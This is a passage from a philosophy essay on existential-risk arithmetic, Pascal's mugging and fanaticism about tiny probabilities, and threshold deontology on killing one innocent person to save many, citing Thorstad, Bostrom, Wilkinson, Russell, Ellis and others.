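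Reducing this century's risk is worth more if later centuries will be better or more populous. Thorstad considers a 10 percent relative cut in this century's risk, still with $r$ at 20 percent. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the cut is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of the time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries, and if it grows with the cube, about 60. Without any growth, making the same proportional cut in every century is worth five-ninths of a century. All these values rise sharply as $r$ falls. In these models, a higher risk of extinction therefore weakens the case for astronomical stakes, though the people most alarmed about extinction often assume that it strengthens the case.

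### Three corrections to the count

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates, including Bostrom's $10^{16}$. His first complaint is that Bostrom's arithmetic concerns cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at some point in the next billion years. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a $10^{-8}$ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must satisfy

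$$(1-r)^{10{,}000{,}000} \ge 10^{-8},$$

which requires $r$ to be about 1.8 in a million or less (Thorstad prints 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than common estimates for this century. A cut of one millionth of a percentage point sounds tiny, but if the risk starts at 20 percent in every century, achieving it would mean making ten million centuries almost perfectly safe.

This is a good objection to presenting the cut as small, but it assumes that later centuries are dangerous too. If they are already safe, a $10^{-8}$ cut in this century's risk saves $10^8$ lives in expectation. Bostrom acknowledges that the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how likely humanity is to ruin its prospects later. He thinks this probability might be low once humanity has developed most of the technology it ever will.

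Thorstad next corrects for background risk, the danger from threats other than the one being reduced. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks by 1 percent, assuming that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years. In the most favourable case Thorstad reports, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. If total extinction risk is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to $50, because people saved from a pandemic may soon die in another catastrophe. If the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

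A background risk of 20 percent per century reduces Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives to 4 billion, and a risk of 0.1 percent reduces them to about $10^{12}$. Background risk has a smaller effect on estimates that depend on an enormous population. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that the Milky Way could support $10^{25}$ lives per century, which gives $4 \times 10^{25}$ expected lives even at a risk of 20 percent. However, that calculation assumes the galaxy is full from the start, and filling it would take a very long time.

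The last correction is for population dynamics. Bostrom and others estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could hold, but people already have far fewer children than the Earth could feed. The average number of children per woman has fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Using 30 billion instead of $10^{16}$ cuts the number of lives saved by preventing extinction by a factor of about 300,000.

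A few decades of trends are weak evidence about the next million years, and Thorstad invites readers to be uncertain about them. Communities with high birth rates might become most of the population, although he notes that their birth rates are also falling. The projection also leaves out simulated minds, which account for nearly all of the $10^{52}$ estimate. Still, a population could stay far below what resources allow without dying out, so some correction seems right even for people who reject this forecast.

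### A dangerous period that ends

People who think the risk is high now often add that it won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Thorstad models this with $k$ centuries at risk $r$, followed by a permanently lower risk $s$. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ then gains

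$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^k\right] + fr(1-r)^{k-1}\,\frac{v(1-s)}{s}.$$

The left-hand term is the benefit during the dangerous period, which can never exceed $v$. The other term is the improved chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, which has no upper limit as $s$ approaches zero. For a 10 percent cut with $r$ at 20 percent, Thorstad's figures include:

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
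|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1.6v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.1 percent | $16v$ | $2.8v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.01 percent | $160v$ | $26.9v$ | $0.1v$ |

So preventing extinction now has astronomical value only if the danger ends soon and the risk stays extremely low afterwards. Thorstad examines several reasons to expect this and finds them inconclusive. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how. Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. He assumes that consumption causes the risk, whereas most people worried about extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, and a pathogen or a hostile AI could probably travel to Mars as easily as people.

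Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that we should give at least some credence to extinction risk falling close to zero, and that may be enough for the argument to succeed. He suggests that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, a possibility that Thorstad sets aside. Suppose that after two dangerous centuries the risk drops to one in ten million per century. The 10 percent cut is then worth about $160{,}000v$. Someone who gives this scenario only a 1 percent chance should still value the cut at about $1{,}600v$, even if it is worth almost nothing otherwise.

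This reply seems right as a point about expected value. Thorstad would need to assign the story a probability below about one in 1.6 million to bring the safe future's contribution down to the $0.1v$ of the simple model, and the fact that the arguments for the story are inconclusive doesn't justify that much confidence that it is false. However, the reply keeps the stakes astronomical by letting an unlikely future dominate the calculation. A 1 percent chance is not unusual, but the same method works with a chance of one in a trillion if the possible future is large enough, and it then faces the same problem as Pascal's mugging.

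### Changing the future without preventing extinction

Even if the stakes are astronomical, it doesn't follow that reducing existential risk is the only way to affect them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a choice about world government. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5 percent. Taking the value of an unimpaired future as 1, the change in expected value is

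$$(1 - 0.99) \times 1 + 1 \times (0.95 - 1) = -0.04.$$

Maxipok recommends the government because it looks only at the gain of 0.01 from survival and ignores the loss of 0.05 afterwards.

A defender of maxipok could say that such cases rarely arise, because almost every future is either nearly worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift towards the best path. The Forethought paper calls this two-way split Dichotomy and argues against it. A permanent dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Different groups could also divide up the galaxy, and if some used their share well and others badly, the future's value could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

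Another defence of maxipok is that nothing short of a catastrophe could affect the far future, because the effects of other changes eventually disappear. The paper replies that AI systems might enforce a constitution indefinitely, or that whoever first claims a star system might be able to defend it forever. It considers such lasting arrangements at least as likely as extinction this century. This judgement is speculative, but the argument against maxipok requires only that such arrangements have a reasonable chance of lasting.

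The world government example gives a strict consequentialist reason to reject some repression even if it reduces extinction risk, since the repression may outlast the danger. But it doesn't give present harms more weight. If the future holds $10^{16}$ lives, an act that improved it by more than one part in $10^{16}$ would outweigh a killing, even if the act didn't make extinction less likely.

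## Pascal's mugger: tiny probabilities of enormous value

In Bentham's Bulldog's reply to Thorstad, an unlikely but enormous future determines the result of the calculation. To test whether we should reason this way, philosophers use a story about a stranger who can promise as much as he likes but is absurdly unlikely to keep his promise.

### Two muggings

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. That number has one more caret than the number of dust specks, which makes it vastly larger.

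The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky argues that a common way of assigning probabilities still implies that the victim should pay. Solomonoff induction bases a hypothesis's initial probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the probability. But enormous numbers can have very short descriptions. Suppose each extra caret adds ten bits to the program, which divides the probability by 1,024. Going from 3^3 to 3^^3 raises the number of people threatened from 27 to about 7.6 trillion, so the expected number of deaths rises by a factor of about 275 million. One more caret gives a number too long to write out, and the probability again falls by a factor of only 1,024.

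An obvious reply is that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people because he got the money. Critics of Blaise Pascal's original wager, which recommends belief in God for the sake of infinite happiness in heaven, similarly argue that for every god who rewards belief there could be another who rewards disbelief, so the infinite rewards cancel out. With finite numbers, the outcomes cancel only if the two chances are exactly equal. One commenter on the post points out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake even a minute imbalance is enough to favour paying the stranger.

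Yudkowsky says he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. But he worries that an AI built to calculate such probabilities would lack the instinct to refuse, and he offers no solution.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with a reward in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. The 10 livres in it are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims that he can grant any finite number of happy days, and Pascal puts the probability that he can and will keep whatever promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is

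$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} - 1 = 99$$

happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal had a better defence earlier in the conversation, when he said he was much less likely to get 20,000 livres than 100. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this. If the probability Pascal assigned to being paid always fell at least in proportion to the size of the promise, a bigger promise would never be a better offer. Pascal gives up this defence when he assigns the same probability to every promise.

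The mugger could also have asked Pascal to commit murder. If he promised to save $10^{18}$ lives in return, and Pascal's estimate stayed the same, killing one person would save 100 lives in expectation. If killing were permitted only above some finite threshold of expected lives saved, the mugger could exceed it by promising to save more.

### Fifty thousand favourable trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem extends far beyond expected value to other ways of evaluating gambles. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and each further trade again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

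| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | $10^{693}$ | about 0.5 |
| 5,000 | $10^{5{,}000}$ | about 0.007 |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | about $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Yet someone who makes all 50,000 trades has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

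We can respond in three ways. We can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which leads to fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). We can be timid and refuse some trade that barely lowers the probability of winning, no matter how much the devil increases the prize. Or we can deny transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

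The argument has the same structure as the one from torture to dust specks, but with probability in place of severity. It is harder to resist in one respect, because there is no natural point at which a high probability becomes a low one, whereas someone could claim that pain changes in kind when it becomes unbearable.

### What it costs to refuse a trade

Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, except that in 1 percent of the cases where it would have worked, it will save only 999. This is plainly an improvement, because when the machine works it almost always saves ten times as many people, and at worst it saves one fewer. Each further improvement multiplies the larger number by ten and saves one fewer person in the same 1 percent of cases. After 1,000 improvements, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving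 $10^{1003}$ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who thinks no number of lives could make up for the drop from 10 percent to 9.9 percent must reject at least one of the improvements.

The most natural reason to refuse a trade is that value has an upper limit. If $10^{10}$ happy years bring a person close to the limit, multiplying them by ten adds almost nothing. But suppose a coin toss gives $10^{10}$ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. With such a limit, raising the prize to $10^{80}$ years while adding one second of misery on tails could make the gamble worse.

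A limit also makes distant events matter, as the ceiling on dust specks does. Beckstead and Thomas point out that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. The same would be true of preventing human extinction.

The view that value has an upper limit can also favor long shots. In another of their examples, a society has a wonderful present and, according to its historians, a wonderful past. It can either benefit everyone modestly, or benefit a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was horrible. If the historians are right, value is already close to its limit and neither option adds much, so the view may recommend the second option.

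Another reason to refuse the mugger is that we should ignore probabilities below some cutoff. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that there may be a principled basis for this but concedes that the cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. The rule also needs a way to decide what counts as one outcome. Ten years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cutoff, and it would be absurd to ignore them all.

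Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each gamble, except to break ties. But a chance of creating $10^{80}$ lives that falls just below the probability cutoff is still no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. The view is also hardly less fanatical, because if the cutoff is one in 100,000, any good we could have for certain is still worse than a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of some greater finite good.

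Others would lower the probability of the mugger's story itself. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Roughly, if a hypothesis gives one person control over the fate of $N$ people, we divide its probability by $N$, because so few people could be in that position. The expected number of lives at stake then no longer grows with $N$. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objects that this could penalise such hypotheses even when they are probable enough to take seriously. Even if the stranger proved his powers by rearranging the stars, a penalty of one in 3^^^^3 would leave his threat negligible. If we applied the penalty to Bostrom's $10^{52}$ lives, we would have to consider it almost impossible that we could affect a future that large, unless we had overwhelming evidence that we could.

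Yudkowsky himself had considered another penalty, against hypotheses that would take a lot of computation to simulate. He worried that it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Given these drawbacks, Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that we should accept every trade. He gives the example of a choice between two charities. One will use $2,000 to prevent a death from malaria for certain. The other will research a speculative form of computing that has a minute chance of one day supporting infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the second is better even if the chance is one in $10^{100}$.

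He admits that this is counterintuitive but doubts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Like the bird survey, the study weakens an intuition without supporting the opposite view.

One of Wilkinson's positive arguments is that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same amount shouldn't change which option is better. Suppose a tiny chance of some enormous good is better than saving one life for certain, but the same chance of a good, however large, is never better than saving a million. Multiplying everything in the first choice by a million would then reverse the verdict. We could avoid this by denying that the tiny chance is ever better than saving even one life, but then some very small drop in probability would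 have to matter more than any increase in value.

A critic can accept the reversal and say it is reasonable to be more cautious when more is at stake. Recent papers against fanaticism include Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) and Birnbaum's *Against being fanatical* (2025). Birnbaum approaches the question through a formal account of how people build normative theories.

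Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation about which historians know fairly little. We can't affect what happened there, but it contributes to the total value of the world's history. Suppose we must choose between a small sure benefit now and a tiny chance of an enormous one. If we are uncertain enough about how good or bad life in the Indus Valley was, the sure benefit barely raises the chance that the total reaches any given level, while the gamble can raise that chance more at every level. An option that is more likely to reach every level is surely better, a principle known as stochastic dominance, so even an opponent of fanaticism has to choose the gamble.

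She also knows that learning the truth about the Indus Valley, whatever it is, would change her mind. Once she knows the value of the past, it adds the same amount to both options, so she again judges the long shot no better than the sure benefit. Wilkinson finds it absurd that she would need years of archaeology to reach a verdict she can already predict.

### Russell's reply

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that fanatics face the same embarrassment. Imagine a gamble in which we toss a coin until it lands heads. It creates two lives if heads comes on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives is

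$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac18 \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots,$$

which is infinite, so a fanatic who goes by expected lives thinks the gamble better than any of its possible results. Now compare it with a second, independent gamble that always creates one extra life. The second is better in advance. But once we learn how it turned out, it has produced only some finite number of lives, and the fanatic would rather have the first gamble. She can predict this change of mind too. If predictable reversals are irrational in general, fanaticism is false.

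He has a similar reply to the complaint about remote galaxies. Suppose W is the original gamble, and X and Y are gambles with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each outcome. W is better than either. If distant events are irrelevant, then having W both here and in a remote galaxy must be better than having X here and Y there.

But suppose we toss one more coin. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, X and Y swap results. Each still has the right probabilities, and together they always create as many lives as two copies of W that depend on the same tosses. So the two copies of W, supposedly the better pair, are no better than X and Y. If we accept stochastic dominance, either distant events sometimes matter or value is more than a count of happy lives.

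Both arguments still support fanaticism when restricted, for example by assuming that distant events are irrelevant only to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. It is hard to see why this principle should hold for those gambles alone. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true and thinks every consistent view is very strange.

Fanaticism also creates a problem for people who use it to defend work on existential risk. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on very weak assumptions, a fanatic will also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. She might then do better to fund Wilkinson's speculative computing than to prevent extinction.

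I think both sides remain reasonable after these arguments. A person who refuses to kill for a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of saving $10^{18}$ lives isn't making an arithmetic mistake, but she should be able to say which of the devil's trades she would refuse.

### The total risk and the difference one act makes

Greaves and MacAskill count fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism, according to a forum summary of Wilkinson's article. Yudkowsky and others deny that the case for reducing existential risk depends on tiny probabilities, because they think the risk of extinction is large. Ord's estimate of one in six is far higher than one in 10 quadrillion.

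However, the $p$ in $p \times N$ is the difference an act makes to the probability of extinction, which can be minute even when the total risk is high. Russell notes that on Bostrom's figures, lowering existential risk by one in $10^{24}$ would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Someone who chose the reduction would almost certainly have sacrificed 100,000 people for nothing, even if the total risk were one in six.

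Some acts may do far better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion-dollar programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. A $1,000 donation then accounts for a reduction of one in 10 billion, which saves 0.8 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that distributing bednets prevents one young child's death for about $3,710, or about 0.27 deaths for $1,000. On these figures, the donation to the programme saves more lives in expectation than bednets would, even without counting future people. If the programme were a thousand times less effective, the donation would save only 0.0008 present lives in expectation, and the argument for it would again depend on an enormous $N$.

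Her own chance of making the difference is still only one in 10 billion. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting, which can be worthwhile even though one person's vote hardly ever decides the result. The comparison is fair where many small contributions add up to a substantial effect. A million donors could pay for the whole programme, but a million people each paying a mugger would almost certainly achieve nothing. Curran would answer that even a great many longtermist projects would probably achieve nothing, but that is a disagreement about how much the projects can do.

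The distinction also affects what a cutoff rules out. Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that longtermism holds even if we ignore small probabilities. We have good reason to agree if the cutoff applies to outcomes. We would then ignore the mugger's 3^^^^3 deaths, which are wildly improbable whatever we do, but still count even a slight change in the probability of extinction, which is not so improbable. If the cutoff applies instead to the difference each act makes, we would ignore the donor's change of one in 10 billion. But then each of a million donors could ignore her own contribution, and nobody would pay for a programme that all of them thought worthwhile.

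Applying the cutoff to outcomes leaves us vulnerable to a subtler mugger. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible claims about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it, rather than on magic powers. If buying the pint lowered the risk of extinction by one in $10^{30}$, and $10^{52}$ lives were at stake, it would save $10^{22}$ lives in expectation.

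The best reply is that we have no idea whether buying the pint would lower or raise the risk. By contrast, we know which way a vote counts, and we may have some evidence about whether a vaccine programme makes a deadly pandemic less likely. Any estimate as small as one in $10^{30}$ is also likely to be mostly error. Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations and the two consider how far this would protect him.

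The same question arises when somebody proposes to kill a person to prevent extinction. A one in six risk of catastrophe this century makes large reductions in risk possible, but it isn't evidence that this killing would reduce the risk by much, or even that it wouldn't make extinction more likely.

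## Killing one innocent person to save many: threshold deontology and its critics

Suppose killing one innocent person is the only way to avert a disaster, nobody doubts that it would work, and everyone the disaster threatens is alive today. Threshold deontologists would allow the killing if the disaster were bad enough. They then have to say how many lives are enough and why, which their critics doubt they can do.

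### Massacres, torture and catastrophe

Nagel suggested his threshold of fifty deaths in "War and Massacre", published in 1972, during the Vietnam War. He wanted to explain why soldiers may not massacre civilians, even to end a war sooner. He described the threshold as one form the prohibition on murder could take, and Cook does not count him as a definite supporter. Nagel also considered a bleaker possibility, that when the stakes are high enough, a person might do wrong whether he kills or refuses to.

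Two years later Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, including the goal of protecting rights. He wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate these limits to avert "catastrophic moral horror". According to *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency* (Wonnell 2011), Charles Fried allowed in 1978 that averting a catastrophe might justify a wrong, but thought the normal categories of right and wrong do not apply in such extreme cases.

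Michael Moore had a practical reason to go further. His *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989) examines the conclusions of the Landau Commission, an Israeli inquiry into how the country's General Security Service interrogated terrorist suspects. The commission found the methods largely defensible, both morally and legally, and concluded that the service could continue its work under existing law.

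Moore argues that good consequences do not ordinarily excuse torturing the innocent. He writes that an interrogator who thinks long-run benefits justify torturing an innocent child is as mistaken as a terrorist who thinks they justify killing civilians, and the legal defence of necessity protects neither. He also doubts that the ban on torture is just a useful rule, and quotes Nagel's remark that we find it almost impossible to think of our own inhibition against torturing children in that way.

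Moore nevertheless accepts a threshold. He borrows an image from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which bad consequences build up behind a constraint like water behind a dam and make no difference until they reach the top. Moore sets the threshold for torturing an innocent person so high that almost every decision an interrogator will face, and perhaps every one, falls below it.

### Shooting down a hijacked plane

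One of the clearest statements of something like absolutism by a modern court concerns hijacked aircraft. In 2005 Germany adopted a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this provision on 15 February 2006. It held that the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this way, and that shooting down a plane carrying innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save other people.

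Defenders of the law had argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court replied that a human life deserves the same protection no matter how little of it remains. It also said it was unrealistic to assume that people who board a plane agree to be shot down if hijackers seize it. None of this reasoning depended on how many people were on the ground.

The court did not decide whether a pilot who shot down such a plane would be guilty of a crime. It also left open whether citizens could have a duty to give up their lives to save the state itself from destruction, since a hijacked plane doesn't threaten that. The ruling may therefore leave room for a threshold, although it would be far above fifty deaths.

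Before anybody boards, each person could turn out to be in the plane or in the building it hits, so a policy of letting the government shoot down the plane might lower each person's overall risk of death. Wonnell discusses whether constraints should give way when everybody could expect to gain from suspending them, and he has defended this general approach elsewhere. But he would worry greatly about letting officials violate constraints on the theory that people would have waived them earlier. He suggests that talk of "inalienable" rights often expresses this fear.

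Another argument for shooting down the plane is that a government that lets it reach its target is also responsible for the deaths there. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, whom Wonnell cites, hold that a government's apparent failure to act is often an action. Zamir and Medina reply in *Law, Economics, and Morality* that a government can have a duty to promote everybody's well-being and still be constrained from actively harming anyone. That seems coherent, and the German court treated the state's duty to protect people on the ground in a similar way.

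The ruling also illustrates why a court might avoid thresholds even if they are right in principle. In *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, Spector distinguishes methods that settle conflicts of rights by degree, such as balancing or applying a threshold, from methods that rank one right above another. He prefers rankings, which judges would adopt through moral deliberation, because weighing rights case by case leaves judges to rely on intuition and decide arbitrarily. Wonnell similarly worries that a government that wants to break a constraint can get the answer it wants by choosing how to describe the constraint and where to put the threshold.

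### Three formulas

Zamir and Medina think threshold deontology can be as rigorous as economic analysis. They propose that we test any act that infringes a constraint against a mathematical function, which gives the amount of good that would justify it. To see why the choice of function matters, let $h$ be the number of people an act kills and $b$ the number it saves. A threshold could then be a fixed number of lives saved, a surplus of lives saved over lives lost, or a multiple of the lives lost:

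$$b \ge T \qquad\qquad b - h \ge D \qquad\qquad b \ge m \times h$$

If $T$ is 1,000, $D$ is 999 and $m$ is 1,000, all three forms permit killing one person to save 1,000 but not to save 999. Rawling's inequality, $n \ge 1 + C$, fits both the surplus and the multiple, because it doesn't specify whether the extra reason against killing counts once for the whole act or once for each victim. When there is more than one victim, the three forms require saving different numbers of people.

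| Killed | Saved | Fixed number (1,000) | Surplus (999) | Multiple (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10 | 2,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden (needs 10,000) |
| 150 in a plane | 30,000 in a stadium | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden (needs 150,000) |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 10 million | 7 billion | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden (needs 10 billion) |

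Saving 1,000 lives can't be the only condition for killing, since that would let us kill 1,500 people to save 1,000. Requiring a surplus of 1,000 lives saved over lives taken avoids that result, but its verdicts depend on how we divide our actions into separate acts. Killing one person to save 600 leaves a surplus of 599, so two such killings are each forbidden. A single act that kills two people and saves 1,200 leaves a surplus of 1,198, so it is allowed. It is hard to see what moral difference combining the killings could make. Requiring that we save 1,000 times as many people as we kill forbids them either way, because the ratio is 600 to one in both cases. This is a strong reason to prefer the multiple.

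The last row of the table comes from Wonnell, who suggests that we might think it right to kill ten innocent people only if this saved 10,000, or 1,000 times as many. By the same ratio, it would be wrong to use an atomic bomb that killed 10 million people but saved a human race of 7 billion, because 7 billion is only 700 times as many. He thinks this is the wrong answer and that no linear rule could handle both cases.

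Strictly speaking, some linear rules can. If we require $b \ge 5{,}000 + 500h$, killing ten people has to save 10,000, and killing 10 million has to save just over 5 billion. But the only reason to choose these figures is that they produce the verdicts we started with. The constant also brings back some of the problem of how to divide up acts.

Wonnell's case may have a simpler explanation. The 10 million people would presumably die anyway if the human race perished, so the bomb takes much less from them than an ordinary killing would. The passengers in the hijacked plane are in the same position. Many people who reject the German court's ruling do so partly for this reason, and a formula that counts only the killed and the saved leaves it out. The case therefore doesn't show that the required ratio falls as the numbers grow.

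A threshold deontologist also has to decide what counts as a benefit and how much the threshold varies. As Alexander describes Moore's view, averting horrors does more than improving people's lives to justify breaking a constraint. Zamir and Medina give lives strict priority over money, so no profit could justify a killing. On the sliding-scale version, the multiple would be smaller for lesser wrongs.

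Wonnell doubts that any such function describes moral thinking well. Our judgements often jump instead of changing smoothly, and we follow rules partly so that we don't keep calculating whether to break them. This is a better objection to using the formulas in daily life than to the formulas themselves. Strict consequentialists say that their principle can be true even if people shouldn't consult it before acting, and threshold deontologists can say the same about their formulas.

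### Why 1,000 and not 999?

Alexander's simplest objection is a question. Is the threshold for killing two lives saved, or 20, or 200, or 2,000, and why? Anthony Ellis turns the question into an argument in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. Terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless I murder someone. Ellis calls murdering one person to save one Act 1, murdering one to save two Act 2, and so on up to Act 400. Threshold deontologists agree that Act 1 is wrong and that Act 400 is permissible, and perhaps required. They therefore seem to accept four claims:

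1. At some number, the act stops being wrong.
2. Any way of choosing that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

The claims are inconsistent, so a threshold deontologist has to reject at least one of them.

Ellis thinks the usual ways of making the number less arbitrary fail. Saying that ten deaths are far worse than two doesn't explain why ten should be enough. Appealing to a wise person's judgement doesn't help either, since the wise person needs something to base that judgement on. Ellis compares the claim that there is a correct but unknown number with the belief that a foetus becomes a person at a precise moment. He thinks that belief is false, but he can at least imagine facts about personhood that we have failed to discover. If the threshold falls at Act 27, there seems to be nothing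 more to learn about 27 deaths that would explain why.

Ellis traces the problem to a mismatch between the two things a threshold deontologist has to weigh. She thinks murder is wrong in itself, but the case for permitting it rests entirely on its results. Ellis contrasts this with speeding to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about how much speeding an emergency justifies, but the speed limit and the exception both exist to protect life, so they know which considerations are relevant.

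The problem is less peculiar to threshold deontology than this contrast suggests. A strict consequentialist who cares about more than one kind of good also needs rates of exchange, for instance between years of pain and years of life, and nobody can derive those from anything more basic. Consequentialists who require only a good enough outcome have an even more similar problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it isn't clear that they can say how good is good enough without being arbitrary. These comparisons suggest that an unexplained rate of exchange is not enough to refute a moral theory, though they don't show where a threshold lies.

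According to Ellis, the most popular answer is that there is no precise number. A thousand grains of sand can make a heap and two can't, but nobody can say exactly how many it takes. A vague threshold explains why it seems silly to ask whether 999 lives are enough when 1,000 are, but not why the vague region lies around 1,000 rather than around ten or a million, which is the harder part of Alexander's question.

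Cook replaces the single number with a range. If the range runs from 50 to 100, killing one person to save fewer than 50 is wrong, killing to save between 50 and 100 is optional, and killing to save more than 100 is obligatory. He would find the ends of the range by asking people about many cases and averaging their considered judgements. Alexander had already rejected such a method, writing that even if almost everyone favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation. Cook answers that threshold deontology is meant only to systematise common-sense morality, so it doesn't need a deeper explanation.

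That reply concedes too much. A person about to be killed could reasonably ask for a better justification than the average opinion of her fellow citizens. Cook also sets aside the judgements of absolutists and consequentialists on the grounds that they conflict with common sense, which settles part of the question before the survey begins. And averaging judgements does not correct for scope insensitivity.

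*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in Heidi Hurd's edited collection on Alexander's work, offers a more promising reply. We may not kill one person to save two because the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save. When enough people can be saved, the duty to save them is the more stringent one, and it prevails for the same reason. The threshold is the point at which the two duties are equally stringent, so a threshold deontologist doesn't have to add anything to her theory to deal with catastrophes.

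This largely answers the charge that thresholds are ad hoc. However, the chapter recognises that we need an account of stringency that doesn't assume the conclusion. An absolutist will say that the duty not to kill prevails in ordinary cases because it always takes priority, so there is no need to measure its stringency. Without an independent measure, appealing to stringency only restates Ellis's problem.

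### Reasons to expect a threshold somewhere

Other philosophers don't specify the threshold but argue that there must be one. Christa Johnson does this in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, starting from respect for persons, which absolutists also claim as their foundation. In her example, a bomb will kill 10,001 people unless Janik kills a bystander who has the detonator inside him. To respect persons, Janik must not treat the bystander in certain ways, but he must also take the 10,001 into account. Johnson argues that he isn't sincerely taking them into account if no number of them could change his decision.

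She then has to explain why a surgeon with five dying patients may not kill a healthy person for his organs. She answers that what we do matters more than what we allow, so we must allow a great deal of harm before we consider doing any.

An absolutist could reply that the 10,001 often do affect his decisions. He would send the only rescue boat to them rather than to a smaller group, and he would give up his own fortune to save them. He refuses only to kill for them. Johnson would probably say that this isn't enough when killing is the only way to save them. Her argument helps show how respect for persons could lead someone to threshold deontology, but it probably won't persuade someone who thinks respect limits how we may help.

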